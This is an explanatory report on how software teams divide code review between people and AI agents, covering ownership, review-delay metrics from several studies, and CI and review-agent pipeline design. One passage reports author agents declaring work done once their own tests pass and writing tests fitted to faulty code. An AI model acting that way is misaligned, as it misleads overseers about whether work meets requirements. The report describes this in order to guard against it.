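# Human-driven and supervised agent workflows in software engineering: what people must own and what review agents can check

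## The two workflows and what code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. For decades both the author and the reviewer were people, but AI coding agents can now fill either role. A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads a codebase, edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail.

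Software teams use such agents in two main ways. In a human-driven workflow, a person directs the work step by step with an agent's help and is responsible for everything produced. In a supervised agent pipeline, an agent completes the whole task, automated checks and a review agent examine the result, and a person approves it either at a set point or only when the risk is high enough to require it. The author agent is the agent that writes the change. The review agent is a separate agent, or a separate run of the same model, that examines the change and either reports its findings or decides whether the change is accepted. A human gate is a point that no change can pass without a person's approval.

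### How a change reaches users

Both workflows follow the same path, which predates them both. It starts when a product manager, a team lead or a developer opens an issue, a short written record of a bug or a wanted feature. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps from there. The developer who takes the issue creates a branch, a separate line of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else's, and saves the work on it in small steps called commits.

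When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes to be checked before they join the main code. (Engineers at Meta call this a diff, a term that elsewhere means only the line-by-line comparison of old code and new.) On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a reviewer finds the description, discussion, commits, diff and results of automated checks in one place, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

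Most of those checks come from continuous integration (CI), which runs automatically on every pull request. A server builds the program with the change in it, runs the tests, and often looks for style errors and security problems. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change that passes every check is ready for a team member to review or for merging. CI finds only the problems that somebody has written a test or rule for.

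Then reviewers read the diff and comment on it. They can approve the pull request, reject it, or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the author adds commits to the same pull request and the reviewers look again. Merging a pull request (called "landing" at Meta) adds its changes to the main code. A person can do this by hand, or GitHub can do it automatically once the pull request meets all the team's requirements.

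Merged code reaches users when a release puts it into production, the live system. Many teams also automate releases, and the GitHub tools that test pull requests can deploy the merged code. A production incident is a failure in live software serious enough for the team to log and investigate. If the new version has a problem, the team can merge a revert, which is a change that undoes an earlier merge. Reverting the code does not reverse any effects the bad version has already had on money or data.

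Each stage produces an artifact, which is any product of the work that someone can check separately. Requirements, designs, code, tests, approvals and releases are all artifacts.

### What reviewers look for

Finding defects is the oldest goal of review. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described formal inspections at IBM, in which a team of about four people with fixed roles met to go through a design or a program solely to find errors. Review later became lighter and moved from meetings into software tools. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and found that they also reviewed code to improve it, to pass on knowledge and to keep the team aware of what was changing.

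Code review has four goals. Reviewers look for defects. They enforce standards so that the next person can read the code and automated tools can update it. They exchange knowledge with the author, and may teach a better technique or learn how an unfamiliar part of the system works. They also maintain a shared awareness of where the code is going, which prevents anyone from quietly changing how the product behaves.

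Companies weigh these differently. Google requires review for nearly every change, and its engineers value review more for making sure other people will understand the code as it ages and grows than for checking correctness. Google also splits approval into three permissions. Another engineer confirms that the code is appropriate and does what the author claims. A code owner, who is responsible for a particular directory, agrees that the change belongs there. Someone certified in the programming language confirms that the code follows its conventions. One person often gives all three, and an author who is a code owner and has the certification needs only the first from someone else.

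Google's split is useful to anyone who wants to hand part of review to an agent, because the parts require different things of the reviewer. A review agent can look for defects and enforce conventions, though it may do so badly, and it can write a clear explanation of a change. But a team gains knowledge and awareness only if people read something, so a team that removes its human reviewers needs another way to build both.

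### One change, two workflows

Suppose an online shop sells a bundle of three identical items for $10.00, and a customer returns them one at a time. The billing service divides $10.00 by three, rounds to the nearest cent and pays back $3.33 on each return. The customer gets back $9.99, a cent too little. On a $20.00 bundle, three refunds of $6.67 come to $20.01, a cent too much. The errors are tiny, but the accounts do not balance and some customers write in.

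The product manager for billing opens an issue and sets the rule that refunds on an order must add up to exactly what the customer paid, with the last refund adjusted to make up any difference. The refund for the third item is therefore $3.34 on the first bundle and $6.66 on the second. The product manager makes this decision about money in either workflow.

In the human-driven workflow, a developer opens the billing code in an editor with an AI assistant and asks it where the service calculates refunds. The developer reads that function and decides that it should track how much has already been refunded on each order. The assistant suggests lines; the developer accepts some and rewrites others. The assistant drafts a test for the $10.00 bundle, and the developer adds one for the $20.00 bundle, then creates the branch, writes the description and opens the pull request. GitHub's *Overview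 of Copilot cloud agent* notes that decisions made during a session like this are lost unless the developer commits them. CI passes, and a colleague who knows billing reads the diff and asks about Japanese yen, which has no cents. The new code rounds to two decimal places in every currency, so it would try to refund ¥333.33. The developer corrects this and adds a test, the colleague approves, and the developer merges.

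In the supervised pipeline, the developer assigns the same issue to an author agent. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, GitHub's agent then creates a branch, opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, pushes commits as it works, and requests the developer's review when it has finished. By default, CI does not run until a person inspects the changes and presses a button, because CI jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. Teams can remove this requirement, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The review agent then compares the diff with the issue and reports that no test covers a currency without cents. The author agent revises the code, CI runs again, and the review agent has nothing more to report.

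The change now goes to human review. The colleague reads the issue, the review agent's report and the lines that calculate money, then approves the change. The developer who assigned the task could not have been the only approver, because GitHub does not count that person's approval of the agent's pull request toward the required number of approvals.

| Step | Artifact | Who acts, human-driven | Who acts, supervised pipeline | Owner |
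|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The rounding rule | Product manager | Product manager | Product manager |
| Design | The plan to track earlier refunds | Developer | Author agent | Developer |
| Code and tests | The pull request | Developer, with suggestions | Author agent | Developer |
| CI | Build and test results | CI server | CI server | Developer |
| Review | Comments or a report | Colleague | Review agent | Colleague |
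| Approval | The recorded approval | Colleague | Colleague | Colleague |
| Merge and release | The new version in production | Developer | Developer, or automation | Developer |
| Revert, if needed | The change that undoes the merge | Developer | Developer, or author agent on request | Developer |

An owner here is the named person who decides on an artifact and answers for its consequences, whether or not they wrote or read every line. This is broader than Google's code owner, who approves changes to a directory. One owner column covers both workflows, because moving to the pipeline changes who does the work but not who makes the decisions. A team has to deliberately keep those decisions with the same people. In both stories, it was also luck that someone or something raised the question of yen.

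### The range between them

The two workflows are part of a wider range of ways to divide work between people and agents. At one end, a person writes the code and a tool suggests the next few lines. Further along, an agent writes the whole change and a person reviews it. This can belong to either workflow, depending on whether the person guided the agent as it worked or saw only the finished change. Further still, an agent writes the change, a review agent checks it and a person approves it, as in the refund example. At the far end, no person looks at the change before it merges, and the team learns about mistakes from tests, monitoring or customers.

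In 2026, vendors let agents do more of the review. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic requests for agent review to pull requests opened by bots, including its own author agent. On 1 September, it went further (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The review agent now gives an opinion on whether each pull request is ready, and administrators can let its approval count toward the number that a repository requires. This setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths, and new commits cancel the agent's approval just as they cancel a person's. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports that another vendor, Cursor, documents an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold that a person sets.

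Together, these settings can let a change reach the main code without any human reviewing it. This can happen when a repository requires one approval, accepts the review agent's, and merges automatically once every requirement is met. A team could turn on each setting separately because it looks sensible, without ever deciding on the combination.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Practitioners describe positions on this range by where the person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of writing, testing and correcting. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes two loops. In the "why loop", people turn ideas into working software and learn from the result. The "how loop" produces the code, tests and other intermediate artifacts. People outside the loop run only the why loop and leave the how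 loop to agents. People in the loop act as gatekeepers where the code is written, often inspecting every line. People on the loop build and maintain the harness, Morris's word for the specifications, quality checks and guidance that control how the agents work.

When an agent produces something unsatisfactory, a person in the loop fixes the artifact or tells the agent to fix it, while a person on the loop changes the harness so that the next artifact comes out right. In the refund example, the person in the loop would correct the rounding for yen. The person on the loop would add a CI check that runs every calculation involving money in at least one currency without cents, which also protects invoices and discounts where nobody has reported a problem yet. A team can do both, and probably should after a near miss in billing.

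*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes a loop specification that a person on the loop might write, with a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory that lasts between runs. For small billing bugs, the trigger could be a new issue with a certain label, the goal could be to make a failing test pass, and the verification step could be to run the full set of billing tests. The stopping rule could be to return the issue to a person after three failed attempts, and the memory could be a file of past decisions about rounding.

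"Human in the loop" is a much looser phrase. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves it for systems in which the AI drives and a person steps in at selected points, and uses "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person makes the decisions with AI support. The practitioner guide *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* is close to the first sense, with an agent doing most of the work and a person approving at chosen checkpoints. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, means something far stricter. Its contributors must read and review everything a language model generated before asking anyone else to review it, and the project bans review tools that post comments without a person checking them first, so a pipeline that satisfies the guide would break LLVM's rules. A policy that "a human must be in the loop" therefore settles very little unless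 it names the checkpoint and specifies what the person has to do there.

### Writing, reading and answering for

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between writing an artifact, reading it, and being accountable for it. There was little reason to distinguish them when one programmer typed every line, but agents separate these roles.

LLVM's policy allows a tool to write a contribution, but the contributor must read it and is always considered its author, fully accountable for whatever the tool produced. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules set similar requirements through the "Signed-off-by" line on each contribution, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Agents must not add that line, because only a human can legally make the certification, and the human who adds it must review all the generated code and take full responsibility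 for it. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for software architecture documents, a draft bears the agent's name until a human expert has reviewed it, and responsibility passes to the practitioner when they sign.

Farrag and Saber point out that an approval on a pull request records only that someone with the authority to approve it did so, not what that person understood or whether they read the diff. That was true before agents, but it matters more when the approver may be the first person to see the code.

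In the refund example, the product manager is responsible for the rounding rule and may never read any code. The colleague reads much of the change without writing any of it. The author agent writes nearly all of it but can't be held accountable, so even a team that considers human review obsolete needs a named person who is responsible for the result. If that person decides not to read every line, they have to choose what to rely on instead, such as the tests for the two bundles, the review agent's report or the colleague's judgement. They remain responsible for yen refunds even if none of these covers them.

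## Measuring whether review is holding up delivery

A team usually considers handing review to an agent because finished work has piled up waiting for human reviewers. Review may be the cause of the delay, but changes also wait for CI, for a release, or for someone to decide what the product should do, and a review agent doesn't shorten those waits. A few months of ordinary records from the code host will usually show whether review is the cause, as long as the team collects them before it changes anything. Once agents write, review and comment, many of the same numbers no longer measure the same things.

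### What to measure

The most useful thing to record is how long each pull request waits, and for whom. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the time into three phases. Coding lead runs from the first commit to the opening of the pull request. Pickup runs from the opening to the first review or comment by a person other than the author. Review lead runs from that first response until someone merges or closes the pull request.

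Suppose the developer with the refund fix opens the pull request at 10:00 on Monday, the colleague who knows billing leaves a first comment at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the developer merges at 11:00 on Wednesday. Pickup took 29 hours and review lead took 20. If most of the team's pull requests look like this, the colleague probably has too much to review. If pickup is short and review lead is long, authors and reviewers are going back and forth, and smaller or better explained changes may help more than extra reviewers would.

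Pickup ends with a human response because a review agent can comment within seconds. If a team counts the agent's comment as the first review, pickup will fall to almost nothing on the day it installs the agent, even though human reviewers take as long as before to respond. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of the review records and about half of all comments.

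| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | Monthly, including developers who opened none | Rises when authors split the same work into more pieces |
| Size | Median lines and files changed | Agents often write longer code for the same behaviour |
| Load per reviewer | Pull requests divided by the people who reviewed that month | An average hides the one person who knows the risky code |
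| Pickup and review lead | Median and 90th percentile, separately for each kind of review | Both fall when more changes skip human review |
| Depth of human review | Shares with a written comment, with a silent approval, and with neither | A comment can be trivial, and a silent approver may have read everything |
| Releases | Number per month, alongside issues resolved | Some teams release after every merge, others once a quarter |
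| Reverts | Share of merges that the team later undoes | Misses faults that nobody noticed or that a new change repaired |

(A silent approval is a human approval without any written comment. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine pull requests in ten finish, and it shows a queue sooner than the median does.)

None of these measures effort, since a pull request can wait two days and take ten minutes to read. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that developers at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes actively working on each of their changes between sending it for review and submitting it. A team can get a rough equivalent by asking reviewers to record their review time for a week or two.

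Merged pull requests per developer is the easiest measure to collect but the worst to use alone. The developer with the refund fix could submit the rounding rule, the yen correction and the two tests as four pull requests and look four times as productive. A change that three people discussed also counts the same as one that no reviewer opened. If managers make the count a target, developers have a reason to raise it even if customers get nothing more.

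### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial coding tools without limits on seats or usage. It later gave He and colleagues its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

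The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own metric increased 2.31-fold.

It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. Developers who adopted AI early were already far more prolific than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would attribute that existing difference to AI. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started in different months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 on adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is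 1.30 divided by 1.10, an increase of about 18%.

By this method, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%. The effect grew with use, multiplying output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the doubling came to everyone at once in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may explain it, so the true effect on the company is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Stricter versions of the method give smaller effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was also concentrated in repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant, so the overall estimate may not apply to a team with an old codebase.

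The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Reviewers therefore had more pull requests to review, and the typical one was larger.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. That is equivalent to going from 100 pull requests for 20 reviewers to 310 for 30, or from 5 per reviewer to just over 10.

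The company absorbed this mostly with automation. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Applied to the round numbers, those percentages give the following:

| Pull requests with | Before | After | Per reviewer, before | Per reviewer, after |
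|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Only silent human approval | 50 | 146 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | none | none |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

The company's records show that the median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and nearly all pull requests beyond it got a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals may be harmless, since a reviewer has less to write when a review agent has already raised the obvious points. But nobody can tell from the records which silent approvals followed a proper reading.

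These review figures describe one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. The company installed review bots in the same period that volume rose, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Tracking only the overall time to merge can hide delays in human review. The company's 90th percentile time from first commit to merge climbed to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that got a commented human review, however, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Fewer pull requests were getting this kind of review, so its delays had less effect on the overall figure.

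For example, suppose changes with a commented review take 70 hours on average and all others take 10. If the share with a commented review falls from 48% to 21%, the overall average falls from about 39 hours to 23, even though nobody has reviewed anything faster. A team that reports only the overall average would mistake this for an improvement in review speed.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human response to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may need longer to understand code that the author didn't write, although the labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

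### What flat reverts cannot show

He and colleagues found no sign in the revert rate that less human review led to more bad merges. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. In the one or two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was not noticeably more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the results don't support a much stronger conclusion.

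If the revert rate stays flat while the number of merges grows, the number of bad merges still rises. For a team that reverts 2% of its changes, 100 merges produce two reverts and 310 produce about six, and each reverted change may have reached customers before it was reverted. At this company, revert pull requests per developer rose by about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose by 1.8 times on the same estimate.

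The revert count also includes only faults that someone noticed, traced to a particular merge and chose to undo. Suppose the refund change had merged without the yen correction and the shop opened in Japan six months later. By then other code would depend on the new function, so the developer would repair it with a new pull request instead of reverting the merge, and the revert count would stay at zero. Agents probably make such repairs more common because they can write a fix quickly.

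Reverts also don't capture slower damage, such as code that works today but is hard to change next year, or that nobody on the team understands. The study by He and colleagues had no data on production incidents. Bhati cites a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In that survey, greater AI adoption was correlated with higher delivery throughput but less stable delivery. Because this correlation is across organisations, it doesn't contradict the finding that reverts stayed flat at one company, but it is a reason to measure more than reverts.

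A better method is to record, for each production incident and customer-reported bug, which merge introduced the fault, what kind of review that merge had, and how long the fault went unnoticed. This takes a few minutes per bug and lets the team compare the merges that people read with those they didn't.

### Slower review at 655 firms

One company with an aggressive target and unlimited tools is an unusual case. A working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, updated on 14 November 2026, has a much broader sample. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises it. The data cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 and come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments. An earlier version, which Jellyfish announced, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The firms adopted AI tools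 at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the changes before and after adoption.

After a firm adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved issues, which are closer to finished work, rose by only 13.7%, and that estimate is borderline statistically significant. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Estimated separately, the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9% and the time spent in active review by 58.5%.

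Reviewers at these firms still scrutinised the extra changes. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, which, combined with the increase in pull requests, implies close to 90% more comments in total. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into coding fell by 22.7% while that going into review rose by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

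This looks quite different from the company that doubled its output, where the share of changes with a written human comment almost halved. The most likely reason is the size of the increase. A firm with a third more pull requests can move some people from writing to reviewing and accept longer waits, but a firm with three times as many can't find enough reviewers that way. The target may also have mattered because it rewarded merging. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are also probably more disciplined than average.

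Woodruff concludes that review is the bottleneck because people are catching bad changes and sending them back. That may be true, but the numbers don't establish it. Pull requests could also outpace resolved issues because developers now use more pull requests per issue, or because they build things that nobody had filed an issue for. To tell these explanations apart, a team would have to sample its slow reviews and record whether each delay was useful, because the reviewer found a defect or prevented a bad design, or wasted, because the pull request sat untouched.

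Extra reviewers are also harder to find than a head count suggests. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A billing team of ten developers may have only two who understand refunds, so load per reviewer needs to be measured separately for each part of the codebase.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These projections depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they explain why managers will press for faster review. A manager who looks only at time to approval cannot tell a better review process from a weaker one.

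### From more code to more releases

Counts of pull requests and resolved issues don't measure how much a team released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at every stage from lines of code to published releases. They matched each AI tool adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. The figures below compare each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with their output before it. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents finish a task alone and open a pull request.

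| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 8.4 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison somewhat overstates how much is lost between commit and release, because autonomous agents do not publish releases themselves and Demirer and colleagues could not isolate those agents' contribution to releases. The 30% comes entirely from autocomplete and interactive agents, which together raised commits by about 145%.

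Large gains among occasional programmers also raise the averages. Interactive agents increased commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is the better guide for a professional team. People also tend to adopt tools when they are busy, which may explain part of the increase. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool with no AI in it, were still making 23% more commits months later, though the AI effects are much larger.

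Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by modeling software development as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new effort. The model's central parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if every pull request needs one review, a second pull request adds nothing without a second review. At high values, extra code could largely replace missing review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

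For one stage, if the incoming work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, output grows by

[w × A^(−3) + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

where w is the weight on incoming work and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Take equal weights, so that w is 0.5, and let AI double the incoming work. Then A^(−3) is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5625, and output rises by about 21%. If the incoming work grows without limit, A^(−3) shrinks to zero, the bracket falls to 0.5, and output rises by about 26%. So the doubling has already produced most of the gain that is available, and after that only more effort at the human stage helps much.

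The weight that best fits the data is 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the gain from doubling to 43% and the ceiling to 59%. But code passes through five such stages on its way to a release, and each one takes a cut. At the fitted values, autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code shrinks to about 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. An unlimited supply of code would do barely better, at about 9.5%. (The close match is no independent test, because they chose the two values to fit these same measurements.)

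The model is deliberately simple and holds human effort fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people into review. Demirer and colleagues also fitted it only to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. Agents produced considerably more pull requests than the model predicts because they help at later stages too. That supports using an agent for review, provided it replaces human effort there. If people must redo the agent's work, the ceiling does not rise.

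These results also don't identify review as the stage that limits releases. Testing, deciding what to build and preparing a release also come between a commit and a customer, and the model doesn't distinguish between these stages. There may be another limit after release. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't grow.

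### When the servers fall behind

At some organisations, code changes now wait for machines instead of people. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. It describes its bottleneck as source control (the system that stores every version of the code), builds and CI. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reports that CI alone copies out the code about 25 million times a day, and that a team of seven spent five months moving the company to its own version control system.

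The two merge figures aren't quite comparable, because the one for May is an average, while the company's chart, as Willison describes it, shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Growth was still very fast by any reading, but merge counts don't measure how much more working software the company produced.

Line-by-line human review stops being possible when there are too many changes. At ten minutes per change, 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours of reading, or 625 people reading for eight hours each. A team with 30 changes a day needs only five hours and can reasonably have people read them all. It should also check its CI times before blaming the reviewers. If tests take three hours and a reviewer responds in one, a review agent will hardly change the total time.

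### Why impressions are not enough

Developers' own answers about whether AI has made them faster may be unreliable, though asking is simpler than measuring. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial from early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be faster. According to Dubach, who discusses the trial on a personal blog, they still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

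The 19% figure is out of date. It was measured with the tools of early 2025, in a setting where people had little to gain from help, and it doesn't cover agents that finish tasks alone. It was unusual even among older trials. Bhati cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI assistance raised completed tasks by about 26%. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is the more durable result, though it too comes from only sixteen people.

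METR has since tried an easier method. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model to estimate, from the record of an agent session, how long a person would have needed for the work. On 34 samples, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. That could distinguish a ten-minute task from a five-hour one, but it is far too coarse to detect a 19% slowdown, or the 12% gain that He and colleagues found when developers started using AI. To measure differences of that size, a team still needs timestamps and a comparison group.

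### Comparing the two workflows

These studies compare people or firms before and after they adopted AI tools. None assigned some teams to a human-driven workflow and others to a supervised pipeline. At the company with the doubling target, developers could work either way with the same tools, and the usage logs don't show which they chose. Late in the period the company also began approving some changes automatically, so its review figures mix several arrangements.

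Demirer and colleagues come closest to comparing the two workflows. Interactive agents, which fit the human-driven workflow, raised pull requests by 65%, and autonomous agents, which fit the pipeline, added another 72% of the developer's original output. But mostly the same people used both, and developers who adopted an autonomous agent also increased their use of interactive ones about fivefold. The data also exclude releases by autonomous agents, so the workflows can't be compared on releases, the stage that matters most to a customer.

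The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that when agents write more code, the demand for review rises under either workflow, and a team has to respond with more reviewing time, longer waits or less human review. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly chose more reviewing time and longer waits, while the company with the target largely chose less human review. In a supervised pipeline, a rule determines which changes people read, whereas in a human-driven workflow, each overloaded reviewer has to decide alone how to handle the extra demand.

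A team can run its own comparison by randomly assigning issues of one kind, such as small billing bugs, to one workflow or the other. It should record the time from issue to release and all the time people spend on each issue, including writing instructions for the agent and repairing its work. Even a few dozen issues in each group may reveal a large difference in effort.

Differences in safety take much longer to detect. If 2% of merges normally lead to a revert and the new workflow doubles that to 4%, the team needs about 1,100 merges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 merges a month in total, collecting both groups takes nearly two years. Most teams will have to decide sooner, so they will need to test the reviewers directly on changes with known defects.

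## Setting up the automated checks and the review agent

A team needs a pipeline that includes the review agent before it can test the agent on known defects. Each change should first pass the checks that need no judgment. The author agent should then supply evidence that the change works, and the review agent should look at the change last. Running the fastest and most predictable checks first leaves less work for the slower and less reliable ones.

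### Checks that need no judgment

A CI server can build the program, run the tests, check types (whether each function receives the kind of value it expects) and perform static analysis, all without a language model. Static analysis searches the code for known bad patterns without running it. A linter is a simple static analyser, mostly for style and conventions.

| Check | What it can decide | What it might catch in the refund change | What gets past it |
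|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Whether the program compiles | A misspelt function name | Code that compiles and does the wrong thing |
| Types | Whether values are of the right kind | Text in place of an amount | A wrong amount |
| Tests | Whether chosen inputs give the expected results | Three refunds that add up to $9.99 | Yen, if no test uses it |
| Static analysis | Whether the code contains a known pattern | A card number written to a log | A mistake that fits no pattern |

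The automated checks cost little and, apart from the occasional unreliable test, give the same result every time. A team can therefore let any failure block the change without asking anyone to weigh it. A language model may report different problems when it reviews the same code twice, so its findings need more care. If the review agent runs before the automated checks, the team may pay for comments on code that doesn't compile and that the author agent may have to rewrite anyway.

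Some checks that need no judgment are too slow to run on every change. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes a library upgrade at the software company Tealium that halved performance. Load tests that took a week to run revealed the slowdown, which no agent had caught. Such tests belong before a release, or on the few changes that could affect speed.

Static analysers also raise false alarms, and an agent can help separate them from real problems. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a security workflow in which two scanners run, then a manager agent assigns specialist agents to investigate the code behind each warning. A person reviews the confirmed problems before asking a coding agent to fix them.

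### Evidence from the author agent

An author agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 sequences of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents built on the code they had produced for earlier requests, and hidden tests graded every step without the agents seeing the results. The models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of the sequences ended with every hidden test passing. The agents tended to submit work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

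An agent that misunderstands a requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. If the author agent assumes that every currency has cents, it will test refunds in dollars, and the tests will pass. It might also run the old refund code, get a total of $9.99, and write a test that expects $9.99. Tests written to fit the code can pass in CI even when the code doesn't meet the requirement.

To expose some of these tests, a team can require at least one new test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Cuadron and Gupta used this rule to select their hidden tests, and a CI server can enforce it by running the new tests against the main branch. A test that expects $9.99 would pass on the old code, so it couldn't prove the fix. The rule doesn't detect missing tests, such as one for yen.

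The expected values should also come from the issue, not from the program's output. The product manager's rule gives refunds of $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34, and anyone can write a test for those amounts before the author agent starts. For code that handles money, a person or a separate agent should write the test first, and the author agent shouldn't be able to edit it. The pull request can then link each requirement to the test that covers it and to CI's record of the result, which is better evidence than the author agent's summary of what it ran.

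### Inside Anthropic's Code Review

The review agent covers what these checks do not. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a typical design. When a pull request opens, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then tries to refute each suspected bug by checking it against how the code behaves. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the affected lines, with a summary.

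On the refund change, one agent might report that the code rounds yen to two decimal places, and another might report that an empty bundle would make the code divide by zero. If the verification step finds that the shop never accepts an order for an empty bundle, it discards the second report. The yen finding appears on the line that does the rounding, with an explanation of how the system verified it.

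Each finding gets one of three labels. "Important" means a bug the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was there before the change. The system's check always ends with a neutral result, which can't block a merge, whatever it finds. A team that wants to block merges can have its own CI job read the number of Important findings. That job must also confirm that the review finished, because a review that crashes or times out ends with the same neutral result and no findings.

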